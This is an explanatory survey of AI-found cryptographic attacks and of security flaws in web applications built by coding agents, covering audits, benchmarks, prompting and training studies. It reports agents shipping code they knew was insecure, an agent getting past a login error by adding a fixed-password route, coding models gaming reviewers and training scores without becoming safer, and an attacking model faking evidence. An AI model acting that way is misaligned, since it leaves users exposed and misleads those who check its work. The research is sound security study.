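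Models have a much stronger record of breaking designs. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for checking who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. An international team designed it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signatures now in use. It had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of a NIST competition for new standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

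HAWK relied on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with very many dimensions. It disguised a highly structured lattice, and an attacker had to recognise that the disguised lattice and the original were the same shape. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of extra symmetry in the lattice. They hadn't established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice.

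Several copies of Mythos worked on the problem together, reading the literature and running experiments. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's program takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Recovering larger keys is still infeasible, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, which would reduce the efficiency that was its main attraction. The designers withdrew it from the competition.

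In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leo Ducas, one of the designers, says that human experts had nearly succeeded with three or four earlier attacks. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one, thinks that only a modest step was missing, and a person reached similar results later the same week. Anthropic sells the model and van Gent had nearly found the attack himself, so each has some reason to favor their own account. The two accounts are compatible, though, since Mythos took a step that the experts hadn't managed, after they had done most of the groundwork.

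This is weak evidence that Mythos could have designed a good signature scheme, because attacks are easier to check than designs. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of tasks in breaking ciphers, reruns each claimed attack with fresh random values and counts the scheme as broken only if the attack succeeds again. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that exact goals and instant feedback make codebreaking unusually suitable for AI agents. HAWK, by contrast, signed and verified messages correctly throughout its two years of review, so a model that had invented it would have looked successful until July 2026.

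Even an attack is hard to check when nobody can run it. Mythos also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical, so the researchers had to check the reasoning behind it. Mythos found the attack in a week, but two people needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. A claim that a new scheme resists every attack would be even harder to check.

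The result is still relevant to design, because designers spend much of their time attacking their own drafts. A team with Mythos might have found the symmetry before submitting HAWK. But someone would still have had to decide how much safety to trade for speed, and Ducas says of his team's choice, "We went one step too far". Anthropic presents AI design of cryptographic schemes as a hope for the more distant future.

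Later work gets a little closer to design. *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes four papers on lattices that Anthropic released on 30 November 2026, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One gives a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the current standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. A group of 21 cryptographers found no practical threat, because the new attack requires far more resources than known attacks at the sizes in use. The other three papers strengthen the case for schemes built on lattices without that structure.

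A computer has checked formal versions of 132 main statements from the papers, though readers still have to judge whether those versions match what the papers claim. The results do not include a new scheme, but a model supplied evidence for both sides of one of a designer's first decisions, which mathematical problem to build on.

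## Access control in applications built by coding agents

Encryption can't protect a patient's record from the clinic's own site, because the site decrypts the record for anyone its code lets in. Here is a page, written in Python with Flask, that gives a patient a stranger's file when she changes 1041 to 1042:

```python
@app.get("/records/<int:record_id>")
@login_required
def show_record(record_id):
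    record = Record.query.filter(
        Record.id == record_id).first_or_404()
    return render_template("record.html", record=record)
```

The line `@login_required` turns away visitors who haven't logged in. The query then fetches whichever record has the requested number. The repair adds one condition to the query:

```python
    record = Record.query.filter(
        Record.id == record_id,
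        Record.patient_id == current_user.id).first_or_404()
```

Now the database returns the record only if it belongs to the logged-in patient. The server works out `current_user` from the session, so the patient can't change it by editing the address.

One of the misconceptions that Siddiq and colleagues found at BASKET's creation level is a different repair, which only requires a POST request:

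```python
@app.post("/records/show")
@login_required
def show_record():
    record = Record.query.filter(
        Record.id == request.form["record_id"]).first_or_404()
    return render_template("record.html", record=record)
```

With the record number moved from the address bar to the body of the request, someone who tests the page by editing the address would think the problem was gone. But anyone can still edit the number with the browser's developer tools. Long random record numbers would help more because they are hard to guess, but a number leaked in a forwarded link would still open the record.

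The correct check for patients also locks out their doctors. If u is the user and r the record, the clinic probably wants something like

$$\text{permitted}(u, r) \iff u = \text{patient}(r) \ \text{ or } \ u \text{ treats } \text{patient}(r)$$

The code has to enforce the access rule wherever it touches a record. According to *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a check must cover both the user who is actually logged in and the object the code is about to touch. It must also end the request when it fails, and be strong enough for the operation, so that permission to read a record doesn't allow changes to it.

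### What a scanner would have to know

The faulty page would be correct on a site where all users may read everything, such as a shared recipe collection. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, explain that a scanner can look for SQL injection with one set of rules per language, but no general rule covers a missing ownership check. Even a scanner given the clinic's rule would have to confirm that no other part of the site already enforces it.

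Duarte and colleagues tested how well scanners and a language model could find 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source applications. The scanners CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them. A language model working as an agent, with no set procedure, found 3. The same model found 19 with ABSENTIA, which lists every route (an address and the code that handles requests to it), infers what the code for each route should guarantee, and looks for a request that would break the guarantee. In two of the 19 cases, ABSENTIA also reported the flaw in the repaired version. A model that checked all of ABSENTIA's reports confirmed 51% of them, so maintainers would have to sort through many doubtful warnings.

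The applications had a median of 220 routes, and an agent without a list of them reads only some parts of the code. ABSENTIA infers the access rules from the application's own code, so if nothing in a clinic's code suggested that records were private, its rule for them would be a guess.

A check that restricts nothing can also mislead a model. Yang and colleagues describe a business-intelligence platform whose users can delete their access tokens, the credentials that let other programs connect. Before deleting a token, the code checks whether the user has permission to delete tokens belonging to a given owner. But it fills in the owner from the user's own identity instead of looking up who owns the token, so the check always passes. Any user who learns the identifier of someone else's token can delete that token. The model they used found nothing wrong with this code. When they asked it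 whether the code restricted deletion, it cited the useless check.

Their own tool, FLINT, uses a model to propose which lines of code protect an operation, then a conventional program to trace where each value in the check comes from. It found 112 previously unknown, exploitable flaws in established projects, including Gitea, Grafana and Strapi, all three of which began years before coding agents existed. Some of the faulty code may be recent, but broken access control is not limited to software written by agents.

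### The audit of 200 live applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on what agents build. Vibe coding means describing an application in ordinary language and letting an agent write it. Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a service that builds websites from a conversation, and then narrowed the results.

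| Selection | Number left |
|---|---|
| Repositories with traces of either tool | 74,800 |
| Documented applications of reasonable size | 38,078 |
| AI wrote the first commit (saved change) and at least 90% of all commits and lines | 9,041 |
| Web applications | 8,695 |
| Web applications live on the internet | 984 |
| Random sample for the audit | 200 |

The median application among the 9,041 had about 8,250 lines of code and just over eight days between its first and last commits. The clinic's site could easily be one of them.

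GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, each audited every application twice, with different security instructions each time. The 800 audits produced 11,150 reports. Deng and colleagues merged the many duplicates and removed flaws that the AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125 candidates.

Another agent then checked whether an attacker could exploit each candidate. It traced the attacker's input through the code, looked for anything that would block it, and tried to construct a harmless attack on the live site. This reduced the list to 1,287. Two authors independently reviewed these and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, which is high, but don't specify whether it measures agreement on exploitability, severity or category.

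Deng and colleagues also had two outside security researchers check 20 of the applications for missed flaws, without seeing the reports. The researchers found nothing that the audit had missed. From this, Deng and colleagues estimate a miss rate below 15%, using the rule of three, by which something that happens in none of n cases probably has a true rate below 3/n (here 3/20). But this is a rate per application, meaning that a similar review would find something new in fewer than 15% of applications. The audit could still have missed a larger share of the flaws, and the estimate leaves out any that the outside researchers also overlooked.

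For the other check, they ran the audit on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop used to teach security, and it found 95.7% of the known flaws. Solutions to Juice Shop's exercises are easy to find online, so the models may have remembered many of them, though some flaws became public after the models' training. The 200 applications therefore probably contain more than 1,186 flaws, but how many more is unknown.

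Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one exploitable flaw, and half of those had six or more. Broken access control was the most common category, with 339 flaws in 64% of the applications. Of the 339, 268 were rated high or critical, and about three quarters were in server-side code. Injection affected 54% of the applications and authentication failures about 52%. One live site, a platform for healthcare providers, exposed a large amount of customer information through broken access control.

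For a random sample of this size, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the 91% and 7 for the 64%, so sampling error can't explain either result.

### Eight failure modes

Two of the researchers also read the code, comments and commit history around each flaw to work out how it arose. They sorted the flaws into eight failure modes, grouped into three classes. In a memory defect, the agent didn't carry a security requirement through the whole project. In an objective defect, it put a working demonstration or a quick fix ahead of security. In a knowledge defect, the agent or the user failed to recognise what security required.

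| Class | Failure mode | Flaws | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (13.5%) | Incomplete change propagation: a protection covers only part of the code | 110 | 66% |
| | Forgotten obligations: a "to do" note stays undone | 50 | 90% |
| Objective (23.1%) | Demo-oriented design: a mechanism is only good enough to show | 174 | 79% |
| | Function-fix side effects: a repair removes an error by weakening a control | 100 | 77% |
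| Knowledge (63.4%) | Insecure instructions: the agent follows an unsafe request | 9 | 100% |
| | Hallucination: the code relies on an invented technical fact | 13 | 62% |
| | Hidden security rules: the code breaks a rule that the request didn't mention | 658 | 58% |
| | User-dependent security: safety depends on a step left to the user | 72 | 67% |

Incomplete change propagation is easy to see in one application that processes video and audio. The agent wrote a check for an access key and applied it to a new group of routes, but left 11 older ones open. In shortened form:

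```javascript
app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)  // new routes need a key
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler)      // an older route needs none
```

A forgotten obligation can be more serious. Another application had a login route like this one, again shortened:

```javascript
app.post('/api/auth/signin', async (req, res) => {
  const user = await storage.getUserByEmail(req.body.email)
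  // TODO: check the password once the users table stores one
  req.login({ userId: user.id }, done)
})
```

One application let anyone who knew a user's email address log in as that user. It went live with this flaw, even though a comment identified it.

As an example of demo-oriented design, Deng and colleagues describe a function called `encrypt` that only converts secret tokens to Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. In another project, the agent followed written instructions to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, and then publish the result.

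Deng and colleagues don't separate design flaws from implementation bugs, but the usual definitions fit most of their categories. Demo-oriented design and insecure instructions are design flaws, because the weakness is part of the plan. Function-fix side effects are mostly design flaws too. For example, one agent got around a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password, which would be unsafe even if coded perfectly. These three categories account for 283 flaws, or 24%.

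Incomplete propagation, forgotten obligations and hallucination are closer to implementation bugs, since the code or its comments show that the agent intended a protection. The 658 hidden-rule flaws include both missing ownership checks, which are conventionally classed as design flaws, and text inserted into a page without escaping, which is an implementation bug. The 72 user-dependent flaws are also mixed. Depending on how these two groups divide, design flaws could make up 24% to 85% of the total. Only 5% of the flaws fall into OWASP's Insecure Design category, mainly because missing access checks have their own category.

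### Whether people do better

The audit is good evidence that small live applications written almost entirely by these two tools usually have exploitable flaws. It doesn't show that the same people would have built safer sites by hand. A fair comparison would need sites that people had written themselves in about a week, with the same auditors and reviewers, and Deng and colleagues had no such sample. According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), benchmark studies of AI-generated code typically lack a matched human baseline too.

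OWASP's survey of applications in general is a doubtful basis for comparison, because papers cite very different figures from it. Deng and colleagues quote an incidence of 3.74% for broken access control, while *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey as finding broken access control in every application tested. The figures could both be right if the 3.74% is an average over the many types of weakness in the category. Deng and colleagues also warn against a direct comparison.

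The sample also contains only public code on GitHub, and a company that reviews its private code might do better. Requiring AI to have written 90% of the commits and lines favours projects with little human involvement. Applications built with other tools might differ, although the rankings for the two tools in the sample were similar, with a correlation of 0.73 for flaw categories and 0.86 for causes. The applications were built by models of different ages, but Deng and colleagues compare only the tools, not the models behind them, so we can't tell from the 91% whether newer models build safer sites.

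The causes of these flaws are less certain than their existence. An attack can confirm that a route is open, but the code and commits rarely show what the user asked for or why the agent left it open. Deng and colleagues attribute only nine flaws to insecure instructions, and they say this number is low because they could identify such instructions only when the project preserved them. Some of the 658 flaws classed as "hidden rules" may therefore have come from insecure instructions. "Knowledge defect" is also a questionable name, and "requirement that nobody enforced" would fit the evidence better, because agents in the audit's later experiments sometimes acknowledged a risk and still shipped the insecure code.

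### Databases open to the browser

On many Lovable sites, there is no server code in which to put an ownership check. The browser sends its queries straight to a database, often hosted by a company called Supabase, with a key that every visitor receives. That key is public by design. What protects the data is row-level security, a feature of the PostgreSQL database system that applies a rule to each row before returning it. For the clinic, the rule might be:

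```sql
ALTER TABLE records ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "Patients read their own records"
ON records FOR SELECT TO authenticated
USING ((SELECT auth.uid()) = patient_id);
```

Here `auth.uid()` is the identity of the logged-in user. With this rule, a patient who asks for every record gets only her own. She gets the whole table if row-level security is off, or if it is on but the rule is `USING (true)`, which every row satisfies. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) also explains that row-level security works on whole rows. If one row held both a doctor's public opening hours and a private phone number, anyone allowed to see the hours could read the number too.

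Matt Palmer found the problem in March 2025 on Linkable, a site built with Lovable. By changing one query, he got the email addresses of about 500 users. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how he and a colleague then tested 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. Their script opened each home page, recorded its requests to outside services, and altered those requests to try to retrieve all the data. It found 303 inadequately protected endpoints in 170 projects, about 10% of those tested.

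The script never logged in or went past the home page, so it couldn't find a site where one patient can read another's record. The true share of vulnerable projects was probably higher. But some of the open tables may have held data meant to be public, and Palmer doesn't say how many of the 303 contained private information. The examples he lists include users' details, transactions and secret keys for other services.

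In April 2025, Lovable added a security scanner, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a table had a rule, so `USING (true)`, which allows access to every row, would pass. When he returned to Linkable in May, the database applied its rules to logged-in users but not to requests without a login. He added a record that marked him as having paid.

The public register of vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-48757, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) marks it as disputed, because Lovable argues that customers accept responsibility for protecting their applications' data. Palmer had a reason to publicise the problem because he worked for Replit, which sells a competing product, but others could repeat his tests.

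Lovable's argument has some merit, since the company can't know which of the clinic's tables are private. But a clinic manager who has never heard of row-level security can't usefully take responsibility for it. A safer default would be to refuse all access until somebody writes a rule. If a rule were missing, the page would show no data, and the manager would notice before any patient was harmed.

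The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes an education app whose access rule was backwards, so it gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked logged-in users. The flaw, reported in February 2026, exposed 18,697 user records.

### Access policies that a solver can check

Developers can also move the rules out of the pages and into a separate policy, written in a language made for the purpose. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, uses one such language to control access to its resources, and Amazon has also released Cedar, a language for applications. In Cedar, the clinic's rule for patients could look like this:

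```cedar
permit (
  principal is Patient,
  action == Action::"readRecord",
  resource is Record
) when { resource.patient == principal };
```

Such policies are simple enough for automated reasoning. Let A(P) be the set of requests that policy P allows. Two policies are equivalent if

$$A(P_1) \setminus A(P_2) = \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad A(P_2) \setminus A(P_1) = \varnothing$$

A solver can compare two access policies by turning their conditions into logical formulas and searching for a request that one policy allows and the other refuses. If no such request exists, the policies agree on every possible request, which testing cannot establish. If there is one, the solver returns it as an example.

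Early results were poor. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had GPT-4 write AWS policies from loose descriptions of 47 existing ones. In most cases, the new policy and the original each allowed some requests that the other denied. GPT-4 did much better with more structured descriptions.

In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) had models explain 587 AWS policies and then rebuild each one from the explanation alone. Most of the reasoning models produced an equivalent policy 86% to 94% of the time, though one did so only 36% of the time. Models without reasoning ranged from 15% to 46%. The mistakes could be small, such as allowing access to everything whose name starts with "project-" instead of one folder called "project-data". The reasoning models were also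 poor at predicting whether a policy would allow a given request, getting 59% to 68% right. Half the requests should have been allowed, so guessing would score 50%.

AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built in 2026, adds a target that the finished policy has to meet. A model breaks the written requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves each one. From these, the system calculates a floor L, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling U, the most that it may allow:

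$$L \subseteq A(P) \subseteq U$$

For the clinic, the floor might include each patient's access to her own record, and the ceiling might add access for the doctors who treat her. If a draft policy also let receptionists read records, the solver would return an example of a receptionist's request that the draft allows, and the system would prompt the model to tighten the policy.

With GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar matched the reference policy in 178 of 200 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. The solver proved that the other 19 policies met their targets, but the policies were still wrong because the targets misrepresented the requirements, which the solver couldn't detect. In 16 of these cases, the floor required access that the reference policy denies. The descriptions were more explicit than real requirements usually are,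 so a one-sentence description like the clinic's would probably give worse results.

The difference was larger on the requirements of iTrust, a healthcare system. AutoCedar's policy decided 179 of 181 requests correctly, while the policy that the model wrote directly got 51 of 189 right, which is worse than random guessing. The totals differ because each policy could express only some of the 208 requests. All of the direct method's decisions seem to come from a single policy, so one bad draft could explain its score.

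Many projects have no written requirements. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models infer the intended rules for 228 real projects from their code, comments and documentation. After automatic repairs, at least 99% of the resulting policies passed the official validity checks for their languages. Between 41% and 56% of the developers' own policies failed those checks, depending on the language, so people find this work difficult too.

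A valid policy can still give the wrong person access, so a different model wrote test requests from the same material, each with the decision it expected. The policies gave that decision 98% to 100% of the time in OpenFGA, a language based on relationships between users and objects, 82% to 87% in Cedar, and 76% to 80% in Rego, a more general language. Some of the disagreements came from errors in the tests, since human reviewers judged 3% to 9% of a sample incorrect. Mostofa and colleagues acknowledge that the two models could also agree on the same mistake, because both worked from the same evidence. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes another system that automatically checks model-written Cedar policies for errors and contradictions, but a consistent policy can still allow too much access.

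Even a perfect policy protects the clinic only if every page checks requests against it and supplies the right facts. The business-intelligence platform did check its rules before deleting a token, but its code listed the caller as the token's owner. The clinic's site would have the same flaw if a page looked up record 1042 and then passed the requester's name to the policy as the record's owner. The policy would allow the request even though the solver's proof was still correct.

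## What makes the results better or worse

Someone who wants a safer clinic site can choose a newer model, word the request differently, add a tool that checks the code, or start from libraries that are harder to misuse. Researchers have tested all of these and found that some help a lot, while at least one makes the results worse even though it sounds sensible.

### Newer models

In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published a comparison of 32 models from seven families, covering three successive releases of each family. OpenAI's and Google's models are proprietary, and anyone can download the models in the other five families. Every model attempted each of CWEval's 119 tasks 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs. The prompts didn't mention security.

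In every family, the newest flagship model wrote secure, working code more often than the first one had, but no family closed the functionality-security gap. With one attempt per task, the newest flagships' gaps ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google's models wrote secure, working code more often over the three releases, although the gap between their share of working attempts and their share of attempts that were both working and secure barely changed. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, wrote working code 69% of the time, compared with 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published gaps imply that the share of attempts that were both working and secure rose from about 38% to 66%, and that the insecure share of working programs fell from roughly 45% to 30%. OpenAI's gap narrowed from 0.30 with GPT-4o to about 0.10 with GPT-5, then widened slightly with GPT-5.6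 Sol.

*Smarter, but Not Safer*, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from the same tasks. It tested four releases each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten attempts allowed per task. The last GPT, Claude and Llama models had gaps of 10, 17.7 and 25.2 percentage points. In its results, GPT's gap narrowed by about 22 points over the whole series and Claude's by about 13. Yet the paper describes the improvement in both as "practically marginal", at about five points, which matches only the first step in each series, such as from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o.

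Llama's gap didn't narrow significantly, and Cannavale and colleagues took this as a sign that open models were stagnating. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the gap narrowed significantly in all five open model families they tested, so the stagnation was probably specific to Llama. Newer models still had a gap in both studies, but calling them "not safer" is too strong.

A newer model can also introduce a weakness that its predecessor avoided. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than their predecessors on a text-search task. Code written by the earlier models searched for the user's exact text, while the newer models' code treated that text as a regular expression, a notation for describing patterns. An attacker can write a pattern that keeps the server busy for a very long time, so a single visitor to the clinic's site could take it offline through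 the search box.

Almost every model failed on log injection. They copied a user's message into the log without removing line breaks, so a patient could add a line that looks like a separate entry, such as one showing that a doctor had opened a file. Removing the line breaks takes one step, which suggests that models fail because they overlook it.

Choosing a smaller, cheaper model from the same family made no significant difference to the gap in 13 of 22 comparisons. In eight of the other nine, the smaller model had the wider gap. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest small model in the study, was less secure than GPT-5 mini in most of the 16 weakness categories that the researchers examined closely. The researchers advise developers to repeat their security checks after every change of model.

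In all these results, the model wrote single functions, and the prompt supplied their names, inputs and libraries, which left the model few design decisions. Several weaknesses appear in only one or two tasks, so an apparent regression may be due to one function. CWEval also predates most of the models, and its tasks may have been in the training data for some of them. That could exaggerate the improvement, though it wouldn't explain why log injection persists.

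### Why asking again rarely helps

Rahman and colleagues report lower failure rates for two of the strongest models. On 80 small tasks, 6% of the working programs written by Claude Opus 5 and 8% of those written by GPT-5.6 Sol failed a security test. The rates for two coding agents were 31% and 34%.

Opus 5 and Sol answered directly, while the agents ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models that could use tools for up to ten steps. The comparison doesn't show that agents write less secure code, because the two groups differed in both the model and the way it worked, and the model probably matters more. Without tools, the 11 open models in the study had rates of 24% to 60% on the full set of 899 tasks. Rahman and colleagues call the results on the 80 tasks directional because the sample is small.

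The KAUGE experiments offer a fairer comparison because they tested the same model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, with and without an agent setup. As an agent, it wrote far fewer insecure programs on CWEval, but only somewhat fewer on BaxBench.

Sol's 8% also depends on the choice of tasks. Rahman and colleagues used 64 tasks from CWEval, in Python, C and C++, and 16 they wrote themselves. On all of CWEval, Sol's gap of 0.13 means that at least 13% of its working programs were insecure.

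Asking a model for several versions of a program seldom helps, because models tend to repeat their flaws. Most of the models tested made three attempts at each task and temperature, and for 86% of the insecure programs, the other attempts were insecure too. Even when one version is secure, the developer has to recognise which one it is.

Rahman and colleagues built SPLASH to help with that choice. It shows a finished program to a second model under two instructions, one to review the code for security and one to review it for style. For each token $c_t$ in the program, it compares how likely the reviewer would be to copy that token unchanged:

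$$d_t = \log p(c_t \mid \text{style review}) - \log p(c_t \mid \text{security review})$$

A high value means the reviewer would leave the token alone when reviewing for style but might change it when reviewing for security. If a check is missing, the high value tends to fall on the next line, where the reviewer would have inserted it. SPLASH adds up the positive values in each statement and picks the program whose worst statement has the lowest total.

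When a model's working attempts included both secure and insecure programs, SPLASH picked a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random pick. On a smaller sample, SPLASH chose correctly 77% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, did so 68% of the time, though the margins of error overlap. No method of choosing among attempts helps when they all have the same flaw.

### Wording the request

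A better request can prevent a flaw. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws from their audit of 200 live applications and restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent for the same feature and checked whether the flaw came back. They tried eight set-ups three times each for every flaw, for 1,680 runs in total.

The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, with a short prompt that a non-expert might write. Each other set-up changed one thing.

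| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | |
| Saying that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% | −14.8 |
| Adding a set of security-hardening instructions to the agent program | 11.9% | −13.8 |
| Asking for well-structured code | 22.9% | −2.9 |
| Asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | −1.9 |
| Using the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% | +0.5 |
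| Using the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% | +13.8 |
| Writing a detailed, professional prompt | 45.7% | +20.0 |

With 210 runs per set-up, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Terra and Sol differ by a single run. The larger effects are probably real, although three runs on the same flaw provide less information than one run on each of three different flaws.

The detailed prompt produced the most surprising result. Deng and colleagues conclude from the records of the runs that agents followed the technical instructions literally and relied less on their own judgement about security. For example, a clinic manager who specifies which database call to use may get that call without an ownership check.

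Detail about security improves the results, as it did when Singh and colleagues supplied the NIST list. Their basic prompt called for a "production-ready" application, but the results included no lockouts or inactivity limits. So although "production-ready" worked well for Deng and colleagues, it can't replace a list of what the site needs.

The phrase worked best when the request had left out a security rule, reducing the resulting flaws from 24% of runs to 6%. When the original project contained an insecure instruction, the flaw came back more often with the phrase than without it, but this comparison rests on only four flaws. The hardening instructions did not reduce flaws from unfinished "to do" items, which appeared in six of 21 runs either way.

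Each run checks for only one known flaw, so a program counted as a success could contain other flaws. The results also don't measure whether the stricter prompts broke any features.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. Deng and colleagues suggest that an unresolved risk should stop the agent from finishing. That would address only about a fifth of the failures they observed, because the agent hadn't mentioned the risk in the others.

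Stricter requirements can reduce the number of programs that work. Farinha tested this on BaxBench's 28 scenarios in three series of runs, two with an agent and one without. The table adds up the three series, so each row covers 84 attempts.

| What the model received | Working programs | Working programs that resisted attack | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic prompt | 73 | 51 | 70% |
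| Requirements from Farinha's security manual | 58 | 49 | 84% |
| Reminders written to match BaxBench's tests | 67 | 58 | 87% |

With the manual's requirements, a larger share of the working programs was secure, but slightly fewer programs both worked and were secure. BaxBench's tests wrongly reject some of the stricter programs, so the true drop is probably smaller. The reminders did better on both measures, but whoever writes the reminders has to know the attacks in advance.

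### Reading the code or attacking it

A second model can also review the code and send it back for repair. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared four sources of feedback over five rounds of repair. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the code for CWEval's 119 tasks. None of the feedback systems had access to CWEval's own tests, which the researchers used only for scoring.

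| Source of feedback | Improvement by its own verdicts, in points | Improvement on the hidden tests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON, which attacks the program and examines what happens | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL, a static analysis tool | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| A model that reads the code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| A model that writes security tests with expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

The model that read the code gave it steadily better reviews, but the code did no better on the hidden tests. The coding model had learned to get better reviews without making its programs safer. This is consistent with the weak effect of asking an agent to review its own changes.

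FALCON instead has one model write a short attack, such as a request for a file outside the permitted folder, without predicting the correct result. The system runs the attack and records what the program does. It then applies fixed rules to find signs of a security failure in that record, and a model judges the cases that the rules do not settle. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 was 88% accurate when judging records of what a program had done, but only 61% accurate when judging source code.

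The attacking model can also produce false evidence, for example by reading the secret file itself and then reporting a leak. FALCON rejects an attack unless the program under test caused the suspicious behaviour.

With this feedback, the number of tasks that GPT-5.4-mini solved securely rose from 73 to 103 out of 119. The gains were much smaller on SusVibes, where agents add features to existing projects. The share of tasks that met the benchmark's security standard rose by three to five percentage points across four models, with GPT-5.4 improving from 20% to 25%. The share of working solutions also rose slightly for every model.

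The gain may be smaller because the right attack is harder to find in a large project. On the clinic's site, FALCON would also need the access rule to recognise a stranger's record as a leak, just as a scanner would.

Reviews can leave programs broken if they don't check that the code works. In *RESCUE*, Shi and Zhang (2025) compared their system of the same name with INDICT, in which several agents criticise a draft for safety and usefulness. INDICT's programs passed the security checks more often than RESCUE's, but it produced the fewest working programs of any method tested. RESCUE, which finds relevant security guidelines and code examples and adds them to the prompt, beat the next-best method by an average of 4.8 points on code that was both working and secure. It also kept 98.7% of the original models' ability to write working code. The models tested are now old, and the researchers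 used CodeQL to judge whether code was secure.

Most studies of secure code generation measure security and function on different sets of tasks (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026), which can hide losses like INDICT's.

### Changing the model itself

Developers can also train models to write safer code, as SafeCoder does with examples of secure and insecure programs. *CWEval* (2025) reports that one model wrote much less code that was both working and secure after this training. SafeCoder did better in KAUGE's BaxBench runs, so the effect seems to vary with the model and the task.

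Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Le and colleagues used it on two small Qwen models, rewarding programs for passing functional tests and for security, and compared several ways to score security. On tasks outside the training set, 69% of programs from the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, were working and secure when FALCON provided the security score during training, compared with 57% for a static analyser and 54% for a model trained to rate code. Combining FALCON with the rating model raised this to 77%.

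During the smaller model's training, the scores from the static analyser and the rating model kept rising even as the security of new programs fell. A developer watching only those scores would have thought the training was going well.

*Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's calculations while it writes, without changing its parameters. Its method, CrypSteer, starts with 48,000 pairs of programs that differ in one cryptographic choice, such as whether they use the modern hash SHA-256 or the outdated SHA-1. A model turns each program into a long list of numbers, called its activations. Subtracting the insecure program's activations from the secure program's gives a "repair vector".

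Repairs for different mistakes produce different vectors, but most of them point partly in the same direction. CrypSteer scales the vectors to equal length and finds a shared direction, v. While the model is writing, it adds a multiple of v to the activations h at each step:

$$h' = h + \alpha \sigma v$$

Here σ measures how widely the activations of different programs vary, and α sets the strength of the change.

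In five open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, this increased the share of programs with the safer cryptographic choice by 5 to 15 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, going from 62% to 77%. Reversing the direction lowered its rate to 33%, which is good evidence that v affects the choice. Someone could therefore also use the method to make a model less secure. The gains remained when the researchers left out the type of mistake they were testing and calculated v from the other nine types.

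The share of programs that were both secure and structurally valid rose less, by 2 to 10 points. Code counted as valid if it parsed or compiled and contained the required operations, whether or not it passed functional tests. At twice the strength, this share fell in four of the five models.

"Secure" has a narrow meaning too. For one type of mistake, the secure version replaces ECB, an encryption mode that reveals repeated patterns, with CBC, which hides the patterns but doesn't detect tampering. CrypSteer also needs access to a model's internal activations, which customers of proprietary models don't have.

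### Safer defaults in libraries

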